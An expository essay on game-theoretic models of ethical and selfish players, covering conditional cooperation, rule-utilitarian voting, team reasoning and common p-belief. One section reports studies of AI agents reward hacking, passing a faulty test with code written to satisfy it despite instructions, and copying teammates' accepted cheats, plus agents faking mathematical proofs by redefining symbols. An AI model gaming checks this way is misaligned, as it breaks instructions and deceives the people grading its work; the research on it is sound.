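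The two games used here would therefore need different priors even for the same people. As in Levine's model, player 2 returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if w is at least 1/3, but passes in the parking game only if w is at least 1/2. Anyone whose w is between these values is ethical in the first game and selfish in the second.

Salonia cites experimental evidence from van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) that the same person can care both about other people's payoffs and about what would happen if everyone acted alike. These two moral motives can lead to different actions, so a single number such as w may also be too simple.

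Even with constant payoffs, people's strategies are only moderately stable. In one study that Baader and colleagues review, half the participants gave the same strategy all three times they were asked over five months. In another, conditional cooperation declined over three months.

### AI agents that copy each other's cheating

Conduct can also depend on what others have just done, and experimenters can control what others do more closely with AI agents than with people. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its solution was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop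 and explain if they could not complete the task. An ethical player here is an agent that obeys those instructions.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Live teammates wrote these records, so part of the difference may be because some problems are easier to cheat on than others.

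Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the records. In one such experiment, the share of agents who cheated depended as follows on the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is much higher than the 7% for the same model working alone, although neither group had seen any cheating. Vaid traced the first round of cheating in teams to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 when agents working alone were given this sentence, and only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it. Estimates of how often this model is ethical could therefore vary widely depending on a sentence that most researchers would think unimportant.

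#### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, in which case agents are conditional ethical players who obey a rule unless the group seems to have dropped it. Or it may only show agents a method they would not have found themselves, in which case they were willing to cheat all along but did not know how, and their honesty when alone was weak evidence of their type.

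The evidence suggests that both matter. The sentence about acceptance contained no method, yet it led many agents to cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was still there to copy. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Warnings helped too, especially before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labelled accepted.

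#### How far it spreads and how long it lasts

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No submission in these networks was labelled as accepted, so seeing the cheat was enough to make many agents cheat.

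The effect could carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem. Seeing an accepted cheat therefore seems to change what an agent does for as long as the cheat remains in its context, without changing the model itself.

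One model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved like an unconditional ethical player. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a model's maker does not reliably predict its type. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A similar case arose without a planted cheater. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a group of agents was trying to prove mathematical conjectures when one found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

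None of these agents betrayed a partner who had trusted them, so player 1 can't use the figures to estimate how often an AI driver would steal her spot. The figures do show that testing agents one at a time can be misleading. If each agent cheats unprompted 7% of the time, independently of the others, a team of 16 has a 69% chance of producing at least one cheat for the rest to copy.

When players are copies of one AI model, nature also draws a single type for all of them. If 80% of human drivers are ethical, player 1 can expect about eight of the next ten to pass. If the next ten cars all run a model that she is 80% sure is ethical, she should give an 80% chance to all ten passing and a 20% chance to none passing. The 80% figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but Harsanyi's prior does because it gives a probability to every combination of types.

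### Can a conditional rule be the type?

The model cannot account for these results if it assumes that nature makes each player simply ethical or selfish and that an ethical player always does the same thing. But a type can also be a rule for responding to others, which stays the same while the player's behaviour changes. Gächter (2007) points out in *Conditional Cooperation* that conditional cooperators cooperate in a group that cooperates and shirk in a group that shirks.

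Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment shows how well this can work. Averaged over all the students, the tables amount roughly to giving

0.96 + 0.425 × (the others' average contribution).

Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat their last contributions. If contributions start at 8 tokens, they fall to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, then settle near 1.7. An observer who judged people only by their contributions would think that ethical players were turning selfish, though nobody's type had changed. The students' actual contributions fell more slowly, partly because they adjusted their expectations gradually and gave more than their tables implied.

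The reply works here because the rule depends on what the other players give, which is inside the game, and because the rule seems stable. Students filled in the tables before the ten rounds in half of the sessions and afterwards in the other half, and the two sets of tables looked much the same. So ten rounds of disappointing partners had not noticeably changed people's rules. Students with steeper tables also responded more strongly to their own expectations in the ten rounds, with a correlation of 0.39. The tables therefore help predict how a group will behave but leave a lot of doubt about any one person.

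It also works for Baader and colleagues' players if a player's type is the weight w and the model uses w to calculate what the player would do at each set of payoffs. A researcher can estimate w in some games and check it in others.

The reply is weaker when conduct depends on something the game leaves out. Asking people to guess before they chose raised contributions from 25% to 43%, although it changed no payoffs and gave no player new information. A rule that responds only to payoffs and information can't explain that increase. One could extend the type to cover the order of the questions or, for an AI agent, each sentence of its instructions, but the model would then need to specify how each type responds to every possible wording. With enough such additions, a "fixed rule" can fit any behaviour after the fact and no longer predicts anything.

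Even when the reply succeeds, it changes what player 1 has to estimate. Suppose drivers responded to theft as the gpt-4.1 agents responded to cheating, so that 9% would normally steal the spot but 86% would after seeing someone else get away with it. If a fraction r of drivers have seen this happen, the probability that player 2 passes is

0.91 − 0.77r.

This is at least 3/4 only if r is at most about 21%. The rules are fixed, but every theft that other drivers see lowers the probability that matters to the next player 1, so an estimate based on drivers who have never seen a theft would make her too trusting.

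## What should an ethical player do when others may not be ethical?

An ethical player needs more than a good estimate of how many other people are ethical to decide what to do. The guilt-prone players described earlier cooperate once the share of ethical players reaches 1/g, but g only measures how bad they would feel, so this threshold doesn't settle what they owe others. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for what a player ought to do. Most aim at the best total result, and they differ mainly in whose behaviour the player should take as given.

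Two versions of the prisoner's dilemma help to tell these rules apart. In the ordinary version a lone cooperator gets 0, and in a harsher version she gets −3. The other payoffs stay the same: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector. The two players' payoffs add up as follows:

| | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary version** | 6 | 4 | 2 |
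| **Harsh version** | 6 | 1 | 2 |

In the ordinary version, cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the other player does, but in the harsh version it does so only if the other player cooperates too.

### Harsanyi's rule utilitarians

Harsanyi, who devised the method of letting nature draw the players' types, was also a rule utilitarian. *The Calculus of Ethical Voting* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2005) describes Harsanyi's rule utilitarian as someone who gains satisfaction from following the rule that would produce the most welfare if everyone followed it. That rule is to cooperate in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

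Harsanyi applied the idea to voting. One vote almost never decides a large election, so people who consider only the effect of their own vote have little reason to vote. In his example, one candidate would be better for society, but a fixed share of people will vote for the other. Suppose 400 people will do so, and 1,000 rule utilitarians could vote for the better candidate. The best rule for the rule utilitarians is that just over 400 of them should vote, preferably those who find it least trouble.

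These voters ask what would be best if all the rule utilitarians followed the same rule, rather than if everyone did, since they take the 400 opposing votes as given. The two questions can have different answers. In the harsh prisoner's dilemma, the best rule for everyone to follow is to cooperate, but cooperating against a selfish opponent gives a total of 1, while defecting gives 2. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* objects to such rules in general because doing your part in the ideal plan may not be the best you can do if you are the only one following it. Choosing the rule that would be best if only the ethical players followed it avoids this problem. Here there is only one ethical player, so she should defect.

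Feddersen and Sandroni object that Harsanyi's example doesn't explain why anyone votes for the worse candidate. If everyone agreed about what was best for society, the better candidate could win with a single vote, and under the best rule everyone else would stay home, so rule utilitarianism can explain high turnout only if people disagree.

### Voters who allow for those who stay at home

*A Theory of Participation in Elections* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2006) therefore models an election with two camps that prefer different candidates. The electorate is so large that no single vote matters, and the burden of voting varies from person to person. An uncertain share of each camp is ethical, and the rest never vote.

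A rule for a camp states which of its members should vote, given their costs of voting. Ethical members rank the possible rules by their camp's chance of winning minus society's total cost of voting. They assume that only the ethical members of their own camp will follow the rule, and they take the other camp's behaviour as given. They gain satisfaction from doing their part, whether that means voting or staying at home. The model's solution is a pair of rules, each of which is the best reply to the other. Each rule in the solution sets a cut-off, and ethical members vote if their cost is below it.

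Suppose a camp could win only if all its members voted, including those who never do. If the ethical members followed a rule chosen as if everyone would obey it, they would vote and still lose. In Feddersen and Sandroni's model, they stay at home because their rule takes into account that some members never vote.

In their main example, the ethical share of each camp is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and voting costs are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Suppose one camp is a minority of 20%, and victory is worth, per head of the population, a tenth of the maximum voting cost. Ethical members of the minority then vote if their cost is in the lowest half of the range, and ethical members of the majority vote if theirs is in the lowest quarter. The minority votes at a higher rate because raising its turnout involves fewer people, so it costs society less. On average,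 5% of the population votes for the minority's candidate and 10% for the majority's. The minority wins if its ethical share is more than twice the majority's, which happens a quarter of the time.

Turnout in this example rises from 15% to about 22% if the camps are equal in size, and to 30% if the election is four times as important. If winning is important enough, all ethical people vote, and turnout averages 50%. More generally, Feddersen and Sandroni show that the smaller camp votes at a higher rate but is less likely to win, and that turnout falls towards zero as one camp disappears.

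Without uncertainty about the share of ethical voters in each camp, there might be no stable pair of rules. A camp in a tied race could win by slightly raising its turnout, and a camp sure to win could save effort by slightly lowering it.

In *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout*, Coate and Conlin tested a model of this kind on Texas referenda about the sale of alcohol. They report that it fitted the data well and did better than a simple model in which people vote to express themselves. Grillo (2020) objects that in such models the strength of people's preferences has no effect on whether they vote, which conflicts with the evidence.

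The moral objection is that these voters cooperate only within their own camp. If both camps in the example halved their turnout, each would be as likely to win as before, and the cost of voting would fall by three quarters. Neither camp does so, because each takes the other's turnout as given, so the two groups of ethical people are in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

Voters therefore make a moral choice when they decide how many people to imagine acting as they do. Alger, Dierks and Laslier (2025), in *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, consider both voters who ask what would happen if their fellow partisans acted as they do and voters who ask this about everyone. Kordonis (2016), in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, lets each player imagine any share of the population following the same strategy. The player only imagines this share, whereas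 Feddersen and Sandroni's voters reason about the share who really are ethical.

### Team reasoning

In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone chooses high. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) cites an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 students did. Standard game theory can't explain why, because choosing high is rational for a player who expects the other to choose high, but choosing low is just as rational for a player who expects low. Altruism doesn't explain it either, since the two players always get the same payoff.

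Team reasoning explains the choice by changing the question from "What should I do?" to "What should we do?" A team reasoner works out which combination of actions is best for the group and does her part in it. The philosopher Christopher Woodard notes that the main objection to this kind of argument is that a subtler form of individual reasoning might also lead players to choose high.

The harsh prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty for two players who both want the highest total. If each expects the other to defect, each should defect, because cooperating alone would reduce the total from 2 to 1. Team reasoners instead compare the combinations of choices, find that mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 6, and cooperate. But the simplest form of team reasoning requires common knowledge that both players think as members of the team.

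#### When the other player may not be on the team

Michael Bacharach developed a version without that requirement, which Gold and Sugden call circumspect team reasoning. Bacharach compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Some players see the dilemma as a problem for "us", and others see it as a contest between two individuals. Let w now be the probability that a player sees it as a problem for "us". Those who do are team reasoners, and the rest defect.

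The team reasoners need common knowledge only among themselves. Gold and Sugden compare them to members of a secret organisation who have all taken the same oath. Each member knows what the others have sworn without knowing who most of them are.

Team reasoners choose the plan that gives the highest expected total, given that only team reasoners will follow it. In the harsh prisoner's dilemma, the plan to cooperate gives

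6w² + 1 × 2w(1 − w) + 2(1 − w)² = 2 + 6w² − 2w.

The three terms on the left cover pairs with two, one and no team reasoners. The plan to defect gives 2 whatever the value of w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/3, and the two plans are equally good if w is 1/3.

The right threshold for w is 1/3, because the plan to cooperate has to serve everyone who might follow it. A team reasoner might object that she already knows she is one, so cooperating gives a total of 6 with probability w and 1 otherwise, which averages at least 2 if w is 1/5 or more. But this reasoning counts some gains twice. Suppose w is 1/4 and 16 pairs play. On average, one pair has two team reasoners, six have one and nine have none. The plan gains 4 points in the first pair and loses 1 in each of the six mixed pairs, for a net loss of 2. Each team reasoner still expects it to do good, because both members of the successful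 pair count the same 4 points.

Bacharach suggested that players who see the problem as "ours" also get a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. That sense may be unreliable. If team reasoners expect strangers to think as they do, as many of McCubbins and colleagues' participants seemed to, they will overestimate w and cooperate too often.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, w doesn't matter, because the plan to cooperate gives an expected total of 2 + 4w, which is never below 2. A team reasoner should therefore cooperate even if she is certain that the other player will defect. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that Bacharach's theory has this implication, and that it deeply concerns Robert Sugden.

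#### Sugden's demand for assurance

Sugden's team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and use team reasoning too, and that they have reason to believe the same of her and each other. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. A country can ratify early, but it has no obligations under the treaty until enough others have ratified it too.

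In later work, Sugden added that each player must do better than the most she could have guaranteed herself. In both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Sugden's players therefore never cooperate with someone they know to be selfish, even when cooperating would raise the total.

It is unclear how much assurance players should demand. Gold and Colman take Sugden's view to imply that players will not team reason unless w is 1. On that reading, two strangers who are each 99% sure that the other is a team reasoner would both defect. But Sugden also allows experience to provide assurance. People who have often seen strangers give directions when asked can expect the next stranger to do so too. Experience always leaves some doubt, so if it provides enough assurance, players can team reason despite some risk of a selfish partner. Sugden's rule then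 needs a threshold, as Bacharach's does.

### Regan's cooperative utilitarianism

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, starts from a game much like Hi-Lo. Two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or not. The numbers show how much good results:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose two people can each push a button. They produce 10 units of good if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Act utilitarianism tells each person to choose the act with the best consequences. If neither pushes, both have obeyed it, because pushing alone would have reduced the good from 6 to 0. Regan wanted a theory whose followers always produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. He proved that a theory can guarantee this only if it tells people how to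 decide, as well as which outward acts, such as pushing, to perform.

Regan's cooperative utilitarianism does so in five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in a joint effort.
2. Find out who else is ready, understands the situation and can recognise the others who are ready.
3. Find out how everyone else is going to behave.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour.
5. Do your part in that plan.

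If Whiff and Poof are both willing to push and each recognises that the other is willing, they push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang's example of a lifeboat that takes two people to launch. A lone volunteer can only wait on the shore, but has done everything morally required.

#### What the cooperators need to know

Goodwill alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Poof wrongly thinks Whiff is selfish and won't push, Poof won't push either. The same can happen if Poof knows that Whiff means well but thinks that Whiff distrusts him. Regan requires cooperators to know that the others are willing and understand the situation, and to have no false beliefs at higher levels, such as about what the others believe of them. This is less than common knowledge, which would require infinitely many true beliefs about each other,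 because a player can lack a false belief without having thought about the matter at all.

Regan also considers a deeper problem. Someone willing to cooperate might still do the wrong thing at the last moment, so Whiff apparently has to know what Poof will finally do before counting him as a cooperator. But if Whiff knows that, he could use act utilitarianism alone to decide whether to push. Regan responds with a decision procedure with finitely many steps, and argues that those who follow it successfully will identify one another and produce the best results they can as a group.

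This settles whether the theory is coherent, but not what players should do when they are unsure about each other. Sobel (2010) notes in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* that Regan deals only with theories whose requirements don't depend on the agent's possibly mistaken beliefs. Suppose Ann is playing the harsh prisoner's dilemma and thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob is willing to cooperate. Under Regan's theory, she should cooperate if he is willing and defect if he isn't, but she doesn't know which is true. Regan says that the theory has natural counterparts that do depend on the agent's beliefs. For Ann, such a counterpart would have to weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities, as Bacharach's theory does.

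### Choosing a moral code for partial compliance

Regan found the basic idea of his theory in a neglected passage by the economist Roy Harrod. Harrod asked when people should follow a useful practice, such as keeping promises, that many others don't follow. He answered that they should if the gain from only conscientious people following it would outweigh the losses.

Modern rule consequentialists face the same question when they choose a moral code. Brad Hooker judges acts by the code that would have the best expected results if about 90% of people accepted it. A code designed for complete acceptance might lack rules for dealing with people who reject it. Michael Ridge considers any single percentage arbitrary, so he proposes calculating each code's expected results at every level of acceptance from 0 to 100% and choosing the code with the best average.

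The two methods can disagree. Suppose a lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets −10, so that the total is −6 when only one player cooperates. If 90% of people accept a rule to cooperate and the rest defect, the expected total is 3.8, compared with 2 under mutual defection, so Hooker's method favours cooperating. The expected total averages about 0.7 over all levels of acceptance, so Ridge's method favours defecting. The rule to cooperate does good only if more than 80% of people accept it, so Hooker's method gives the wrong answer when half the population is ethical, and Ridge's does when 95% is.

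A rule that depends on the actual share of ethical people would avoid both mistakes. In the harsh version with a payoff of −3, the rule would be to cooperate if that share is at least 1/3. Under Ridge's method, this conditional rule scores slightly higher than always cooperating (an average total of 3.04 instead of 3). Under Hooker's method the two rules tie, because they have the same results at 90% acceptance. But a conditional rule is harder to teach and follow, and people who misjudge the share will misapply it.

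### Facing a selfish player

Suppose Ann is ethical, and everyone knows it. If she also knows that Bob is selfish, she has nobody to cooperate with and can only choose the best act given that he will defect. If she is unsure about him, the plan to cooperate gives an expected total of 1 + 5w in the harsh version, where w is the probability that he is ethical. The threshold is 1/5 here because only Bob's type is in doubt, so nothing is counted twice. The rules give these answers when the goal is the highest total:

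| Rule | Bob is selfish, ordinary version | Bob is selfish, harsh version | Bob may be selfish, harsh version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best if everyone followed it** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Best for ethical players, given the rest** (Harsanyi's voters, circumspect team reasoning) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate if w ≥ 1/5 |
| **Assured team reasoning** (Sugden) | Defect | Defect | Defect unless assured |
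| **Cooperative utilitarianism** (Regan) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate only if he is in fact willing |
| **Best code** (Hooker, Ridge) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate, unless the code refers to w |

Feddersen and Sandroni's approach belongs in the second row if we replace their voters' goals with the total payoff. In the last row, we assume that the code may treat people differently if they are known to be selfish.

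In the ordinary version, under every rule except Sugden's, Ann should let Bob exploit her. She then gets 0 instead of 1, and he gets 4 instead of 1. The other rules agree because they have the same goal, and their different ways of reasoning about groups no longer matter once Bob is certain to defect.

The parking game has a similar result. The total payoff is 3 if player 1 waits, 3 if she moves aside and player 2 steals the spot, and 5 if she moves aside and he passes. Because moving aside never reduces the total, a player 1 who cared only about the total would do so if there were any chance that player 2 was ethical, although the trust threshold for her own payoff is 3/4.

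### Must an ethical player accept exploitation?

The case for accepting it is that Ann gives up 1 point and Bob gains 3. Someone who counts everyone's welfare equally will think Bob's gain outweighs Ann's loss, and Bob's selfishness doesn't make his welfare matter less.

The same reasoning can imply far more demanding duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner's dilemma devised by Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which two soldiers must hold a mountain pass or flee. If both stay, they stop the enemy but will probably be injured (a payoff of 2 each). If both flee, the enemy captures them (1 each). If only one stays, that soldier dies (0) and the other escapes (3). If we treat these payoffs as welfare, one soldier staying gives a total of 3 and both fleeing gives 2, so a soldier who knew that the other was about to run would have a duty to die covering the escape.

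Most people would call staying while a comrade runs heroic, not obligatory. A duty to make sacrifices for others usually depends on their need, and the soldier who runs needs help no more than the one who stays. He also refuses to make the same sacrifice for his comrade, so it is odd to say that his comrade owes it to him.

A higher total payoff can also leave some players worse off. Suppose half of all players are ethical (w = 1/2) and cooperate in the harsh prisoner's dilemma. Since w is above 1/3, this raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.25, but ethical players average 0 while selfish ones average 2.5. Ethical players do at least as well as under mutual defection only if w is 2/3 or more. When w is between 1/3 and 2/3, they do worse than under mutual defection, while selfish players gain more than they lose. Regan and Bacharach accept this because their cooperators aim at the good of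 everyone, including people who refuse to cooperate.

Refusing every risk of exploitation would be a mistake, though. Two ethical strangers who can't recognise each other as ethical would then never cooperate, however rare selfish players were. An ethical player has good reason to accept some risk so that she can cooperate with others who are willing, but not when she knows that the other player is selfish.

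A compromise is to aim at the highest total, but to require cooperation only if ethical players can expect to do at least as well as they would by refusing to trust anyone. This applies Sugden's test of mutual benefit to average results instead of demanding assurance. When both players' types are in doubt, the thresholds are 1/3 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and 2/3 in the harsh one, and player 1 keeps her usual threshold of 3/4 in the parking game. Ethical players would sometimes miss a chance to raise the total, as in the harsh version when half of all players are ethical. They could still choose to sacrifice some of their own expected payoff out of generosity, but they would have no duty to do so.

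## Does it matter what players believe about each other's beliefs?

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, Ann and Bob each knew that the other was a conditional ethical player, but one of them still defected because of a mistake about the other's beliefs. Cooperation can also fail when nobody has made a mistake.

The argument comes from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, two friends want to eat together at whichever of a restaurant's two branches their favourite chef is working in. Going to the second branch alone is expensive. Only one friend learns where the chef is, and her computer emails the other if the chef is at the second branch. The computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. However many messages arrive, both friends go to the first branch if they are perfectly rational.

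### Messages that prevent cooperation

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ethical players lose g = 2 in utility by exploiting a cooperator, so they cooperate only if they think the other player is at least 1/g = 50% likely to cooperate. It is common knowledge that player 1 is ethical. Player 2 is ethical with probability 0.8 and otherwise selfish.

If player 2 is ethical, his computer automatically sends player 1 a message saying so. Her computer confirms receipt, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. The players then choose, each knowing only how many messages their own computer has received.

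1. Suppose player 1 has received nothing. Either player 2 is selfish (20% of all games) or he is ethical and his message got lost (8%). The probability that he is ethical is therefore 8/28, or 0.286, so she defects.
2. Suppose player 2 is ethical but has received no confirmation. Either his message got lost (10%) or it arrived and her confirmation got lost (9%). The probability that it arrived is 9/19, or 0.474. If it didn't arrive, she defects, so she is at most 47.4% likely to cooperate. He defects too.
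3. Suppose player 1 has received one message but no reply to her confirmation. She now knows that he is ethical. But by the same arithmetic, her confirmation is only 47.4% likely to have arrived, and if it didn't, he is in the position just described and defects. So she defects.

The same argument applies at every later message. When player 2 is ethical, nine messages arrive on average. Each player then knows that the other is ethical, knows that the other knows it, and so on for several levels, but both still defect.

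Without any messages, the players could have cooperated. Player 1 would have relied on the prior of 0.8, which is well above her threshold, and an ethical player 2 would have had no reason to doubt her. She would have averaged 2.4 points, and player 2 would have got 3 if ethical and 4 if selfish, whereas with the messages they each get 1.

Making the network more reliable doesn't help. If each message gets lost with probability e, a player waiting for a reply gives probability (1 − e) ÷ (2 − e) to their last message having arrived, which is below 1/2 for any e above zero. A much higher loss rate helps, because player 1 then learns little from receiving nothing. If 30% of messages get lost, she still thinks a silent player 2 is 55% likely to be ethical. She can therefore cooperate whether or not she hears from him, and an ethical player 2 can rely on her cooperation.

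### What saves cooperation

Slightly stronger scruples can be enough for cooperation. With g = 3, the threshold is 1/3. Player 1 still defects if she has received nothing, because 0.286 is below the threshold. But player 2 can now cooperate without a confirmation, because the 47.4% chance that she received his message is above it. Once player 1 has a message, she knows that he is ethical and will cooperate with or without a confirmation, so she cooperates too.

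Both players therefore cooperate in the 72% of games in which the first message arrives. In another 8%, player 2 cooperates but player 1 defects because that message was lost. As usual with conditional players, mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

The threshold for cooperation is g = 19/9, or about 2.11. A pair of players with g = 2 and a pair with g = 2.2 have nearly the same ethics and may have received exactly the same messages, but only the second pair can cooperate.

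A shorter exchange also works. If g is still 2 but player 2's computer sends one message and expects no reply, he is 90% sure that it arrived. He therefore cooperates, and player 1 cooperates if she receives it, so they again cooperate in 72% of games. If one confirmation follows and everyone knows it is the last, player 1 is 90% sure that it arrived, and they cooperate in 65% of games. With ten messages in all, they cooperate in 28% of games, because all ten have to arrive. Confirmations make cooperation less likely here because a player who expects a reply and doesn't get one has reason to think that the last message never arrived.

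### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a measure of how close players are to common knowledge. A player p-believes something if, given their information, they give it a probability of at least p. Write B(E) for "both players p-believe E". Then E is common p-belief when all of the following hold:

B(E), B(B(E)), B(B(B(E))), …

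This is the earlier definition of common knowledge with "p-believes" in place of "knows". *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) restates an equivalent test from Monderer and Samet that avoids checking infinitely many conditions one by one. E is common p-belief if some event F has happened and, whenever F happens, both players assign a probability of at least p to F itself and to E.

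When the message arrives in the single-message version, player 1 is certain that it did, and player 2 is 90% sure. Both are certain that player 2 is ethical. It is therefore common 0.9-belief that he is ethical.

A weaker definition of common p-belief would require only separate chains, such as "player 1 p-believes that player 2 p-believes that player 1 p-believes E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two definitions as equivalent, but Morris shows that every chain can hold almost all the time at a p close to 1 while E is never common p-belief, even at p = 0.51. The definitions differ because a player can give 90% probability to each of two statements but only 80% to both being true, and such gaps add up from level to level.

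### Monderer and Samet's result

*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995) states the result in a form that fits the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player's action is a best reply whenever that player believes the other will do their part with probability at least p. Then there is an equilibrium in which the players choose those actions whenever it is common p-belief that the payoffs are as assumed. For two conditional ethical players, p is 1/g, so they can cooperate whenever it is common 1/g-belief that both are ethical.

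*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives a short proof. Let F be an event that passes the test above, with p = 1/g. Each player plans to cooperate whenever they give F a probability of at least 1/g. If F has happened, both players give it at least that probability, so both cooperate. A player who cooperates under this plan therefore believes the other will cooperate with probability at least 1/g, which is all a conditional ethical player needs.

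The highest possible p thus determines how strong the players' scruples must be:

| Communication | Highest p at which player 2's ethics can be common p-belief | Lowest g that allows cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| **One message, no confirmations** | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| **One message, unlimited confirmations** | 0.474 | 2.11 |

The figure in the last row stays at 0.474 whether one message arrives or a thousand. So near-certainty at every level can replace common knowledge, but exact knowledge at even many levels cannot, because players may be too unsure at the next level up. The table also illustrates Morris's point that more information can reduce common p-belief, since unlimited confirmations lower it from 0.8 to 0.474.

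### When almost everyone is ethical

Kajii and Morris show that whether these difficulties disappear when selfish players are rare enough depends on the players' thresholds. If the two players' thresholds add up to less than 1, an event that is almost certain beforehand will almost always be common p-belief at those thresholds, whatever private information the players receive. If they add up to 1 or more, some pattern of information prevents this, however likely the event was. Each threshold here is 1/g, so they add up to less than 1 only when g is greater than 2.

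Morris cites a bound that shows how fast the guarantee weakens. Let P be the prior probability that both players are ethical. If g is above 2, the probability that their ethics are common 1/g-belief is at least

1 − (1 − P) × (g − 1) ÷ (g − 2).

With P = 0.99, this is 98% for g = 3 and 89% for g = 2.1. With g = 2 there is no guarantee. Even if 99% of player 2s are ethical and only 1% of messages get lost, when player 1 receives no message she thinks the probability that player 2 is ethical is just under 1/2, and cooperation unravels as before.

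### How much can distant beliefs change?

The message game makes defection the only reasonable choice, but a small change to it has the opposite effect. Suppose player 2 is a conditional ethical player with probability 0.8 and an unconditional one otherwise, so he is never selfish. His computer sends the first message only if he is conditional. Again, g = 2 and 10% of messages get lost.

If player 1 receives nothing, she thinks there is a 71% chance that player 2 cooperates unconditionally, so she cooperates. If a conditional player 2 gets no confirmation, he thinks there is a 52.6% chance that his message got lost. She cooperates if it did, so he cooperates too. The same reasoning applies after every later message, so both players always cooperate.

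After ten messages in either version, the players know that they are both conditional, that they both know this, and so on for about ten levels. The versions differ only in the doubt that remains beyond those levels, which is about selfishness in one and unconditional kindness in the other, and this difference determines whether the players cooperate.

This version adapts an example from Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), which proves that the effect is general. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of every action that is not a best reply to any remaining belief. When two conditional ethical players have common knowledge of their ethics, both cooperating and defecting are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz show that for any rationalizable action and any number of levels,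 say 50, there is another situation in which the player's first 50 levels of belief are almost the same and that action is the only rationalizable one.

So a researcher who knows the players' beliefs to 50 levels still can't rule out either result. A solution concept that always selects mutual cooperation because it is better for both players would be wrong in some situations that look the same to the researcher.

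This is consistent with Kajii and Morris's guarantee for g above 2, because their guarantee concerns what happens in most games, while Weinstein and Yildiz consider players who already have particular beliefs, however unlikely those beliefs were. With g = 3, for example, cooperation still unravels if only 40% of player 2s are ethical and 60% of messages get lost. Two players who have exchanged ten messages then know a great deal about each other and still defect, but so long an exchange would occur only about once in ten thousand games with an ethical player 2. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that people often simply find themselves with beliefs and have no earlier stage with known probabilities to look back on.

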